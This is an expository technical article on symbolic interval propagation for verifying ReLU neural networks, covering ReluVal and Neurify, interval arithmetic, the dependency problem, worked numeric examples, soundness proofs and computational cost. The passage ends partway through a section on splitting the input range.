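# Symbolic interval propagation for ReLU networks: ReluVal and Neurify

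## Interval bounds for ReLU networks and the dependencies they lose

Symbolic interval propagation computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's outputs over a whole range of inputs at once. It is a method of neural network verification, the field that tries to prove that a trained network never breaks a stated rule. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with a tool called ReluVal, and the same group followed with a refined tool, Neurify, later that year. Both tools build on interval arithmetic, an older and simpler technique that computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Interval arithmetic is fast, and its bounds always contain the true range, but on neural networks they are often far too wide to be useful because the calculation ignores which quantities depend on the same input.

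Testing alone cannot provide such guarantees, because a network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many possible inputs. A network that does well on a large sample can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small perturbations that change the output unexpectedly. Wang and colleagues had in mind systems such as ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses neural networks to choose its advice, where one mishandled corner case could kill people.

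### The verification problem

A feedforward network passes its inputs through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer i computes zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ is the matrix of weights, bᵢ the vector of biases and z₀ the input x. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the outputs can be negative.

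*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the verification task as showing that a network f maps every input x in a set X to an output f(x) in an allowed set Y. Here X is a box, meaning that each coordinate of x can take any value between its own lower and upper limits. For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most some small amount, and Y would contain the outputs in which the correct class scores higher than every other class.

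Proving such a property means bounding a number. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, write a single requirement as cᵀy + b ≤ 0, where y is the vector of outputs and c and b are fixed, and then look for the maximum of the left-hand side over the box. If the maximum is above zero, the input that attains it is a counterexample; otherwise the property holds throughout the box. An upper bound on the maximum is enough for a proof if that bound is zero or less. With several requirements, the same test applies to the largest of their left-hand sides. Since cᵀy + b is a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant, one can add it to the network as a final neuron and bound that neuron from above.

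The exact maximum is hard to compute because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general. Each ReLU can be on or off, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Before 2018, most verifiers used a solver, sometimes one specialized for neural networks. Reluplex and Planet relied on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over the on and off cases with linear arithmetic. NSVerify and MIPVerify wrote the network as a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each ReLU not already known to be on or off. Wang and colleagues considered solver overhead the main obstacle, so they computed bounds instead.

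Bounds are sound if they always contain the true range, but sound bounds may still be loose. Suppose a sound method returns [0, 22] for an output. If the permitted maximum is 25, the property holds, even if the network reaches only a small part of that interval. If the permitted maximum is 20, the result is inconclusive, because some input may drive the output above 20, or the part of the interval above 20 may be overestimation. Proving a violation requires a concrete input that breaks the rule, which an interval does not supply.

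Liu and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definitions. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete one also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. They warn that a solver can be wrong if it answers "violated" whenever its computed output set extends outside the allowed set. Much current work phrases the question in reverse. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether some input produces an output that satisfies a condition φ. If φ describes a failure, the answer "unsatisfiable" proves safety.

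### Interval arithmetic through a network

The fastest way to obtain sound bounds is to compute two numbers for every neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u, such that the neuron's value lies between them for every input in the box. These are the neuron's concrete bounds. *Practical aspects of interval computation* (Moore, 1968) derives the rules for updating them from elementary inequalities. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying x by a positive number p gives [pa, pb], and multiplying it by a negative number n reverses the order of the endpoints, giving [nb, na]. Subtracting y is the same as adding −y, so x − y lies in [a − d, b − c].

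For a whole layer these rules combine into two formulas, which *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) sets up by splitting the weights according to sign. Let W⁺ keep the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The bounds on the weighted sums are then

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A neuron's lower bound uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The neuron's upper bound uses the opposite choices. Each weight is used once per bound, so computing both bounds takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

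ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A ReLU is stable if the bounds show that its input never changes sign over the box, so that it acts as either the identity or zero throughout. It is unstable if the bounds allow both signs. For example, an input in [3, 8] passes through unchanged, one in [−5, −2] becomes zero, and one in [−2, 5] gives an output in [0, 5].

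Naive interval propagation repeats these steps from the inputs to the outputs. Recent papers call it interval bound propagation (IBP). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods.

Wang and colleagues argue that the result always contains the true range because of a property called inclusion isotonicity. If the intervals that enter an operation shrink, the interval that comes out cannot extend beyond the old one. Addition, multiplication by a constant and ReLU all have this property, and so does any chain of them. When each coordinate of an input x from the box is treated as an interval of zero width, the interval calculation returns exactly f(x). Widening those intervals to the full box gives an interval that still contains f(x), and this holds for every x in the box. The argument assumes exact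 arithmetic, and it doesn't limit how much wider than the true range the interval may be.

Interval bounds are exact in the first layer because each input enters each weighted sum only once. For this reason, *InTAct* (2025), which uses intervals to protect a network's earlier skills while it learns new tasks, applies them to only one layer of weighted sums at a time. ReLU keeps the bounds exact for each neuron taken separately. The bounds start to become wider than necessary in the second layer, where a neuron adds up values that share inputs.

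### The dependency problem

Wang and colleagues give a minimal example in which one input x feeds two neurons, which compute 2x and −x, and the output is their sum. For x in [0, 1], the true output range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic correctly assigns [0, 2] to the first neuron and [−1, 0] to the second, but adding these intervals gives [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, and −1 only if those values were swapped. This overestimation is called the dependency problem, and it arises because interval arithmetic treats quantities that share an input as independent.

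The second example is a small network for an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are an intruder's distance x, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The goal is to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron, 2x + 3y | 11, at x = 4, y = 1 | 27, at x = 6, y = 5 |
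| Second hidden neuron, x + y | 5, at x = 4, y = 1 | 11, at x = 6, y = 5 |
| Output, from the two intervals | 11 − 11 = 0 | 27 − 5 = 22 |
| Output, from the expression x + 2y | 6, at x = 4, y = 1 | 16, at x = 6, y = 5 |

Both hidden neurons are positive throughout the box, so both ReLUs are stable and change nothing. The neurons' intervals, [11, 27] and [5, 11], are exact, but the interval for their difference, [0, 22], is too wide and fails to prove the property. A difference of 22 would require the first neuron to equal 27, which happens only for an intruder at distance 6 and angle 5, and the second to equal 5, which happens only at distance 4 and angle 1. No single intruder is at both positions. A difference of 0 is impossible for the same reason, since it would require the same two positions with the neurons swapped.

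As x and y range over the box, the pair of hidden values traces a parallelogram with corners (11, 5), (15, 7), (23, 9) and (27, 11). The two intervals describe the rectangle around it, which has twelve times the area. The values 22 and 0 come from the two corners of the rectangle that the parallelogram does not touch. Numerical analysts call the repeated boxing-in of a slanted shape the wrapping effect.

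This example can be fixed by keeping each hidden neuron's linear expression, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and substituting the input ranges only at the end. The subtraction then becomes (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Each input now occurs once, so the range is [6, 16] and the property holds. ReluVal extends this idea to whole networks with symbolic intervals.

Unstable ReLUs limit how much precision cancelling terms can recover. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and ranges over [0, 1], but intervals give [0, 2] because they bound each term by 1 separately. No linear expression equals |x| on [−1, 1], so cancelling terms cannot recover the exact answer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes the loss at a single neuron, where keeping only the endpoints discards the relation between z and ReLU(z), so every pair in a rectangle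 counts as possible.

The overestimation grows with depth because each layer starts from the inflated intervals of the one before. Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, called the general phenomenon an error explosion. When each step uses the results of the previous one, their overestimation factors tend to multiply, and after a few steps the interval can be too wide by orders of magnitude. Kern and colleagues conclude that deep networks are particularly prone to this.

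Many researchers train networks with interval bounds in the hope of making those bounds tight, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved limits on what this can achieve in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They also showed that, for networks with one hidden layer and any radius α below 1, there is a set of on the order of 1/α points, a distance of 2 apart, for which no choice of weights allows an interval proof of robustness within α of every point. Better training therefore cannot remove the obstacle altogether.

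*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) still describes the dependency problem as a fundamental issue that bound-propagation methods often run into, including methods that carry linear bounds. The problem also appears in recurrent layers, which feed their state back in at each step. According to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), if the decay factor a(h) depends on the state h that it multiplies, bounding the two separately loses the link between them.

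### Earlier remedies in numerical analysis

Interval arithmetic and its loss of dependencies were known long before 2018. Hansen (2001), in *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*, dates Moore's idea of interval arithmetic to the spring of 1958. A technical report on its use in computers appeared by January 1959, followed by a Stanford dissertation in 1962 and the book *Interval Analysis* in 1966. Moore wanted the computer to compute guaranteed bounds on its own errors. By 1968 he had explained that the method treats each interval as "the range of values of a distinct real variable", so errors that would cancel in a subtraction no longer do. His example was the inversion of large matrices by Gaussian elimination, a long calculation with many repeated variables and subtractions, where actual errors were often much smaller than the computed bounds.

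Moore had two remedies. One was to cut the input range into pieces, bound the function on each piece and take the union, which makes the bounds as sharp as one likes but takes more evaluations. The other, from the 1966 book, was to rewrite the function around the midpoint of the interval, in what he called the centered form. *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981) reports that with the ordinary method, the error in the bounds shrinks in proportion to the width of the input interval. Moore showed by examples that with the centered form it shrinks with the square of the width, and he conjectured that this holds in general.

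The difference is easy to see in x(10 − x), which Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) use as an example against ordinary intervals in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*. Substituting x = 4 + u, where 4 is the midpoint, gives 24 + u(2 − u).

| Range of x | True range | Ordinary intervals | Centered form |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5] | [21, 25] | [15, 35] | [21, 27] |
| [3.9, 4.1] | [23.79, 24.19] | [23.01, 25.01] | [23.79, 24.21] |

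Ordinary intervals are five times as wide as the true range in both rows. When the input range is ten times narrower, their excess width falls from 16 to 1.6, and the centered form's excess falls from 2 to 0.02.

Hansen (1975), in *A generalized interval arithmetic*, made the idea systematic. The method writes each input as its midpoint plus a deviation u and carries the terms linear in the deviations through the calculation, with intervals as coefficients. It replaces only higher-order terms, such as u², with their bounds. Hansen (1993), in *Computing Zeros of Functions Using Generalized Interval Arithmetic*, illustrates it with (1 + x₁x₂)/(x₁ + x₂) for x₁ in [0.8, 1] and x₂ in [1, 1.2]. The true range is [0.98, 1]. Ordinary intervals give [0.818, 1.223], and the generalized version gives [0.978, 1.012]. The method works best with narrow inputs and variables that occur many times. For other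 functions or wider ranges, ordinary intervals can be tighter.

Comba and Stolfi developed affine arithmetic for computer graphics, where programs use guaranteed ranges to find where a ray of light meets a surface. They write each quantity as x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ, where the coefficients xᵢ are numbers and each "noise symbol" εᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. Two quantities that share a symbol are partly dependent, and their coefficients describe that dependence, so subtracting a quantity from itself gives exactly zero, and 3x − x gives 2x.

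In the aircraft example, the distance becomes 5 + ε₁ and the angle 3 + 2ε₂. The hidden neurons are then 19 + 2ε₁ + 6ε₂ and 8 + ε₁ + 2ε₂. Subtracting the second from the first cancels terms just as it did to produce x + 2y. The difference is 11 + ε₁ + 4ε₂, which ranges over [6, 16].

Affine arithmetic replaces any operation that is not a weighted sum plus a constant with an approximation of that form, and adds a new noise symbol to cover the error. Comba and Stolfi acknowledge that this loses information, because later steps treat the new symbol as independent even though the error is a function of the old ones. In a ReLU network, the weighted sums need no approximation, and neither do stable ReLUs, which are either the identity or zero. A method of this kind therefore has to lose information only at the unstable ReLUs.

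## ReluVal's symbolic intervals (2018)

Wang, Pei and colleagues presented ReluVal at the 27th USENIX Security Symposium in 2018. For each neuron, ReluVal keeps a symbolic interval, which is a pair of linear expressions in the network's inputs, Eq_low and Eq_up, that bound the neuron's value at every point of the input box. As in affine arithmetic, symbolic intervals lose information only at unstable ReLUs. At these ReLUs, ReluVal replaces both expressions with constants, except in one case where it can keep the upper expression.

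### Building the expressions

In the first layer, a neuron's weighted sum is already a linear expression in the inputs. Both bounds therefore equal w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b, where k is the number of inputs. For every later layer, ReluVal computes

Eq_up′ = W⁺Eq_up + W⁻Eq_low + b and Eq_low′ = W⁺Eq_low + W⁻Eq_up + b,

where Eq_low and Eq_up on the right-hand sides belong to the previous layer, after its ReLUs. These are the formulas of naive interval propagation with expressions in place of numbers. Wang and colleagues print the formulas without the bias b, which Liu and colleagues include.

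Liu and colleagues append a constant 1 to the list of k inputs, so that each expression can be stored as a row of k + 1 coefficients, the last of which is the constant term. A layer then has two matrices, one for the lower expressions and one for the upper, and the update is a matrix multiplication.

The benefit comes from collecting terms. Kern and colleagues point out that each input occurs only once in each expression, so it cannot take its lowest and highest values at the same time. In their example, two neurons have the upper expressions ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 and ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and the next neuron adds their values and subtracts ½. Each upper expression has a maximum of 2, so adding the maxima and subtracting ½ gives an upper bound of 3.5. Combining the expressions first cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 1.5, whose maximum is 2.5. The cancellation works here even though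 the expressions are only bounds on the two neurons, not their exact values.

Eq_low and Eq_up both equal a neuron's true weighted sum if no earlier layer has an unstable ReLU. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) prove this by induction in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced Neurify. If the whole network has no unstable ReLUs, the range of each output is exact too. The aircraft example in the previous section has none, so its lower and upper expressions are both x + 2y.

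### Turning an expression into numbers

ReluVal needs numbers at two points: at each ReLU, to find out which signs its input can take, and at the output, to compare the result with the property. It gets them by concretization, which replaces a linear expression by its minimum or maximum over the box. Suppose input i has center cᵢ and radius rᵢ, so that it ranges over [cᵢ − rᵢ, cᵢ + rᵢ]. The expression a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ then has

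minimum = a₀ + Σaᵢcᵢ − Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ and maximum = a₀ + Σaᵢcᵢ + Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ.

The minimum and maximum of a linear expression over a box are its value at the center minus and plus a spread, which is the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times the radius of its input. The formula is exact because the inputs vary independently within the box, so every term can reach its extreme at once. For x + 2y with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], the center is (5, 3) and the radii are 1 and 2. The value at the center is 11 and the spread is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives [6, 16].

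The formula also implies that a ReLU in the first layer is unstable exactly when the spread is larger than the absolute value at the center. In an image classifier where every pixel may change by ε, the spread is ε times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, so a neuron connected to many pixels can become unstable at a small ε.

For regions that are not boxes, only this step needs to change. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) gives the general formula for inputs within a distance ε of a center. If the distance is Euclidean, the spread becomes ε times the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. For ReluVal, Wang and colleagues suggest the cruder approach of enclosing such a region in a box, but leave it to future work. A proof for the box would also cover the region, but a violation in the box might lie outside the region.

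### The rule for ReLUs

At each ReLU, ReluVal computes concrete lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input, where l is the minimum of Eq_low and u is the maximum of Eq_up. It then applies one of four rules.

| State of the ReLU | Condition | New Eq_low | New Eq_up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | minimum of Eq_low ≥ 0 | Eq_low | Eq_up |
| Always off | maximum of Eq_up ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, Eq_up never negative | minimum of Eq_low < 0 ≤ minimum of Eq_up | 0 | Eq_up |
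| Unstable, Eq_up can be negative | all other cases | 0 | maximum of Eq_up |

For an unstable ReLU, zero is a safe lower bound because a ReLU never returns a negative value. If the upper expression, Eq_up, is negative somewhere in the box, it is too low there to be an upper bound, so ReluVal replaces it with its maximum over the box, a constant that is high enough everywhere. If Eq_up is never negative, ReluVal can keep it, because it is at least as large as both zero and the ReLU's input, and the ReLU returns the larger of the two.

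This exception can apply only after an earlier layer has lost some precision. In the first layer with unstable ReLUs, Eq_low and Eq_up are still identical, so if one can be negative, the other can too. ReluVal must therefore replace every unstable neuron's expressions in that layer with constants.

Descriptions of the rule vary slightly. In the text of the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues treat the two expressions separately. They keep the upper one if its minimum is positive and otherwise replace it with its maximum. Taken alone, this would be wrong for a ReLU that is always off. An input in [−5, −2] would get a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of −2, although the output is 0. Their pseudocode avoids the error by testing for this case first and setting both expressions to zero. The Neurify paper's shorter summary of ReluVal describes only numeric bounds for unstable ReLUs and omits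 the case where the upper expression is kept.

ReluVal goes through the layers in order, updating the weighted sums and then applying the ReLU rule. In the last layer, it skips the ReLU rule and returns the minimum of Eq_low and the maximum of Eq_up for each output. It also records whether each ReLU is on, off or unstable, and uses this to help choose an input to bisect if the bounds are inconclusive. According to Wang and colleagues, the prototype also handled leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. They left smooth activation functions such as tanh to future work.

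Computing a separate range for each output can lose precision when a property compares two outputs. Suppose the outputs are x + 1 and x, with x in [0, 2]. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [0, 2], overlap, so comparing them cannot prove that the first output is always larger. Subtracting the expressions cancels x and leaves exactly 1. Writing the comparison as a final neuron, as described earlier, preserves this cancellation.

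### An example with one unstable neuron

Take two inputs, x in [1, 3] and y in [0, 2], and three hidden neurons with the weighted sums a = x + y, b = x − y and c = y + 1. The next layer computes

f = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(c).

The box is centered at (2, 1) with radius 1 in each dimension. At the center, b equals 1, and it varies by up to 2 in either direction, so b ranges over [−1, 3] and its ReLU is unstable. The other two hidden neurons are always active, with a in [1, 5] and c in [1, 3].

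The true range of f follows from the two states of the unstable neuron. If x ≥ y, then f = (x + y) − (x − y) − (y + 1) = y − 1. If x < y, then f = (x + y) − 0 − (y + 1) = x − 1. In both cases f = min(x, y) − 1, so it ranges over [−1, 1].

| Quantity | True range | Naive intervals | ReluVal's expressions | ReluVal's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | x + y and x + y | [1, 5] |
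| ReLU(b) | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | 0 and 3 | [0, 3] |
| ReLU(c) | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | y + 1 and y + 1 | [1, 3] |
| f | [−1, 1] | [−5, 4] | x − 4 and x − 1 | [−3, 2] |

ReluVal replaces b's upper expression, x − y, with its maximum, 3. The lower expression for f is therefore (x + y) − 3 − (y + 1) = x − 4, and the upper one is (x + y) − 0 − (y + 1) = x − 1. Over the box, x − 4 has a minimum of −3 and x − 1 has a maximum of 2.

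The naive interval is 9 wide, ReluVal's is 5 wide, and the true range is 2 wide. ReluVal's interval is narrower than the naive one because y cancels between a and c. Naive propagation reaches its lower bound of −5 only by setting y to 0 in a and to 2 in c. ReluVal's remaining error comes from b. Its upper bound of 2 combines x = 3 with ReLU(b) = 0, but b is positive when x = 3 because y never exceeds 2. Its lower bound of −3 combines x = 1 with ReLU(b) = 3, but ReLU(b) reaches 3 only when x = 3.

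Wang and colleagues put the error from concretizing a neuron at up to u, its upper bound. Here u is 3. The constant 3 is too high by 3 wherever x ≤ y, and the constant 0 is too low by 3 at x = 3, y = 0. This error becomes the gap between f's two expressions, x − 4 and x − 1. In general, subtracting the two update formulas gives

Eq_up′ − Eq_low′ = |W|(Eq_up − Eq_low),

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Gaps from different neurons always add up and never cancel, whatever the signs of the weights.

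### Keeping the upper expression

Suppose a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(f + 1). Adding 1 to the lower and upper expressions for f gives x − 3 and x. These range over [−2, 0] and [1, 3], so the computed bounds on the neuron's input are −2 and 3, and the ReLU counts as unstable. The input is actually the smaller of x and y, which is never negative, so the ReLU appears unstable only because the lower expression is loose.

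Since the upper expression x is at least 1 throughout the box, ReluVal keeps it and replaces the lower expression with 0. The output therefore lies between 0 and x, which gives the interval [0, 3], compared with a true range of [0, 2] and a naive interval of [0, 5].

Replacing x by its maximum, 3, would give the same range at this neuron, so keeping x in the expression helps only in later layers. Suppose this layer also has a second neuron, with the weighted sum d = ReLU(a) − ReLU(c) + 1. Both of its inputs are stable, so the sum simplifies to d = x. Let the network's output be ReLU(f + 1) − ReLU(d), which equals min(x, y) − x and has a true range of [−3, 0].

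| Treatment of ReLU(f + 1) | Lower expression | Upper expression | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper expression kept, as in ReluVal | −x | x − x = 0 | [−3, 0] |
| Upper expression replaced by 3 | −x | 3 − x | [−3, 2] |
| Naive intervals throughout | none | none | [−5, 5] |

Because ReluVal keeps the symbolic expression, x cancels and the bounds are exact, even though an earlier layer lost precision. Naive propagation also bounds d too loosely, by [−1, 5], and so treats d's ReLU as unstable, whereas ReluVal computes that d equals x and is always positive.

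### Why the bounds are sound and never looser than naive intervals

Wang and colleagues state that ReluVal's output interval contains the true range and lies inside the interval given by naive propagation. They argue informally that concretization can only overestimate, and that naive propagation is a degenerate form of the method that keeps no symbolic expressions. Induction over the layers proves both claims, assuming exact arithmetic; rounding errors need separate treatment.

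The soundness proof uses induction on the layers to show that Eq_low ≤ z ≤ Eq_up for every neuron value z and every point of the box. This holds for the inputs, which are their own expressions. Suppose it holds for the values entering a layer. Multiplying the inequalities by a positive weight preserves their direction, and multiplying by a negative weight reverses it, so the update formulas swap the two expressions when the weight is negative. Adding the terms and the bias then gives valid lower and upper expressions for each weighted sum.

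At the ReLU, write ẑ for the weighted sum and z = max(0, ẑ) for the output.

- If the ReLU is always on, ẑ ≥ Eq_low ≥ 0 throughout the box, so z = ẑ and both expressions remain valid.
- If it is always off, ẑ ≤ Eq_up ≤ 0, so z = 0.
- If it is unstable, z ≥ 0 justifies the new lower bound. The new upper bound is either Eq_up itself, when that is never negative, or its maximum, which is positive. Either one is at least 0 and at least ẑ, so it is at least z.

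The claim therefore holds for every layer. At the output, every value the network can produce lies between the minimum of Eq_low and the maximum of Eq_up.

For the comparison with naive intervals, let L and U be a neuron's naive bounds. The claim is now that the minimum of Eq_low is at least L and the maximum of Eq_up is at most U. For the inputs, both are equalities. The step for weighted sums rests on a simple fact: the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the separate minima, because a single point of the box may not minimize every term. Hence

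min(W⁺Eq_low + W⁻Eq_up + b) ≥ W⁺min(Eq_low) + W⁻max(Eq_up) + b ≥ W⁺L + W⁻U + b.

The right-hand side is the naive lower bound for the next layer. The same argument with the inequalities reversed applies to the upper bound. ReluVal's bound is tighter than the naive one whenever terms in the same input cancel, because the first inequality is then strict.

The ReLU step keeps ReluVal's interval inside the naive one. Naive propagation turns [L, U] into [max(0, L), max(0, U)]. If the ReLU is always on, ReluVal's minimum is at least 0 and at least L, and its maximum is at most U. If the ReLU is always off, ReluVal returns 0, which the naive interval contains because L cannot be positive. If the ReLU is unstable, L is negative and both methods give a lower bound of 0. In both unstable cases, the new upper expression has the same maximum as the old one, so that maximum is still at most U.

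Because this holds at every neuron, ReluVal identifies every stable ReLU that naive propagation does, and sometimes more, as at d. Each additional stable ReLU lets it keep expressions it would otherwise have discarded, which can also tighten the bounds on later layers.

### When the expressions gain nothing

The proof guarantees only that ReluVal's output bounds are no worse than those from naive intervals, and the gain on a particular network and box can be zero. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, symbolic intervals cut the error in these bounds by 85.67% compared with naive intervals.

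This happens when ReluVal concretizes an entire layer. If every ReLU in a layer is either always off or unstable with an upper expression that can be negative, the lower and upper expressions of every neuron in that layer become constants. The next layer's expressions then combine only constants, and no later step can reintroduce the inputs. From there on, ReluVal updates its bounds exactly as naive propagation does, though it still benefits from any tighter bounds it found in earlier layers. If the concretized layer is the first hidden layer, there are no such tighter bounds, because interval bounds on the first layer's weighted sums are already exact. ReluVal then returns the same output interval as naive propagation.

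*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* contains a small network on which this occurs. Its inputs are x in [−2, 2] and y in [−1, 3], and it has no biases. The first hidden layer computes s = 2x + y, in [−5, 7], and t = −3x + 4y, in [−10, 18]. Both ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal passes on only the constant pairs 0 and 7, and 0 and 18. The second layer computes

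p = 4ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(t) and q = 2ReLU(s) + ReLU(t),

and the output is ReLU(q) − 2ReLU(p). With nothing but constants to work with, ReluVal bounds p by [−36, 28] and q by [0, 32], and the output by [−56, 32]. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* reports the same interval for naive propagation. Checking the on and off cases by hand gives a true range of [−33, 18.9], rounded to one decimal. A sloped upper expression at the unstable neurons would lower the upper bound to 24.29.

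This defect affects problems in which the input box is centered on the origin and the first layer has no biases. Every weighted sum in that layer is then zero at the center of the box, so its range is symmetric about zero and every ReLU with a nonzero weight is unstable. The simplest case is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], which ReluVal bounds by [0, 2], as naive intervals do.

Most boxes lie between these extremes. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues observe that for most networks, only a small proportion of the ReLUs are unstable over a given input range. That proportion depends on the size of the box, since the spread of each expression grows with the radii. They had acknowledged in the ReluVal paper that wide inputs can cause many concretizations, and they addressed this by bisecting the input to make the radii smaller.

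Even without concretization, symbolic intervals help only if the network combines opposing effects of the same input, so that terms cancel. If the aircraft network added its two hidden neurons instead of subtracting them, the output would be 3x + 4y, with a range of [16, 38]. Adding the neurons' intervals, [11, 27] and [5, 11], gives the same range, because both neurons reach their maximum at the same corner of the box.

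### Time and memory

ReluVal takes more time and memory than naive interval propagation because it propagates expressions instead of numbers. In a network with k inputs, suppose a layer has n neurons and receives values from m neurons. Running the network on a single input takes nm multiplications for this layer, one per weight. Naive propagation takes 2nm multiplications and stores 2n numbers. ReluVal multiplies each weight by a row of k + 1 coefficients instead of one number, so both figures grow by a factor of k + 1, to 2nm(k + 1) multiplications and 2n(k + 1) stored numbers. Finding the minimum and maximum of each expression adds about 4nk multiplications, which is a small share of the total when m is large.

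The first hidden layer takes less computation because its expressions are its weights and biases. Once a layer is complete, ReluVal can discard the previous layer's expressions, so memory use depends on the widest layers and not on the network's depth.

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and on a network for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The MNIST network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. For propagation from one hidden layer to the next, the formulas above give the following values.

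| Cost for one layer | ACAS Xu, 50 to 50 neurons | MNIST, 512 to 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2,500 | 262,144 |
| Multiplications, naive intervals | 5,000 | 524,288 |
| Multiplications, ReluVal | 30,000 | about 412 million |
| Stored numbers, naive intervals | 100 | 1,024 |
| Stored numbers, ReluVal | 600 | 803,840 |

On ACAS Xu, ReluVal does six times the work of naive propagation, and on the digit network 785 times. Memory is not a serious obstacle in either case, since the expressions for the larger layer need about 3.2 megabytes with the 32-bit numbers that ReluVal uses. The time spent on multiplications matters more, particularly because the search repeats the whole pass for every smaller box. Wang and colleagues used OpenBLAS, an optimized library for matrix arithmetic, to do the multiplications. In early experiments with Neurify, which propagates expressions in the same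 way, they found that matrix multiplication largely determined the speed of the analysis.

Later work describes the same scaling. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* reports that naive intervals take time on the order of one ordinary pass through the network, and that carrying linear expressions forward from the inputs takes that time multiplied by the number of inputs. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) also reports that the computation for linear bounds grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but it counts four network evaluations for naive intervals rather than two. Four is correct for a program that stores W⁺ and W⁻ as full matrices, zeros included, and multiplies each by both l and u.

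A program can fold fixed inputs into the constant term, so only inputs that vary need their own coefficients. In one of Wang and colleagues' ACAS Xu tests, the intruder's distance ranges from 400 to 10,000 while the other four inputs stay fixed. Each expression then has just two numbers, a coefficient for the distance and a constant, and the pass takes about twice as much computation as naive propagation.

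## Splitting the input range: ReluVal's search and its results

When ReluVal's bounds are too loose to prove a property, it splits the input box in half and bounds each half separately. The intervals are narrower on a smaller box, and some unstable ReLUs become stable, so ReluVal can keep their linear expressions. Moore had already proposed splitting the input range to tighten interval bounds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) applied the idea to neural networks before ReluVal, with an algorithm that always splits the widest input. Methods that alternate between bounding and splitting are called branch and bound.

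### The search loop

ReluVal starts with the whole input box and repeats four steps.

1. Propagate symbolic intervals through the network to bound the outputs over the current box.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, mark the box as safe and move on to the next one.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, report that input as a counterexample and stop.
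4. If the midpoint passes, halve the range of one input and apply the same steps to both halves.

ReluVal has proved the property for the whole input box once no undecided boxes remain. It reports a timeout if it reaches a preset iteration limit first. To look for violations, Wang and colleagues mention checking random sample points in one passage and checking the midpoint by default in another. Liu and colleagues confirm that the original program checks only the midpoint. Their own version also reports a violation when the computed output range lies entirely outside the allowed set, since every input in the box then breaks the rule.

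The aircraft network from the first section shows the effect of one split. Naive intervals bounded its output, (2x + 3y) − (x + y), by [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Splitting the range of y in half gives the following bounds, still with naive intervals.

| Box | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in [4, 6], y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
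| x in [4, 6], y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

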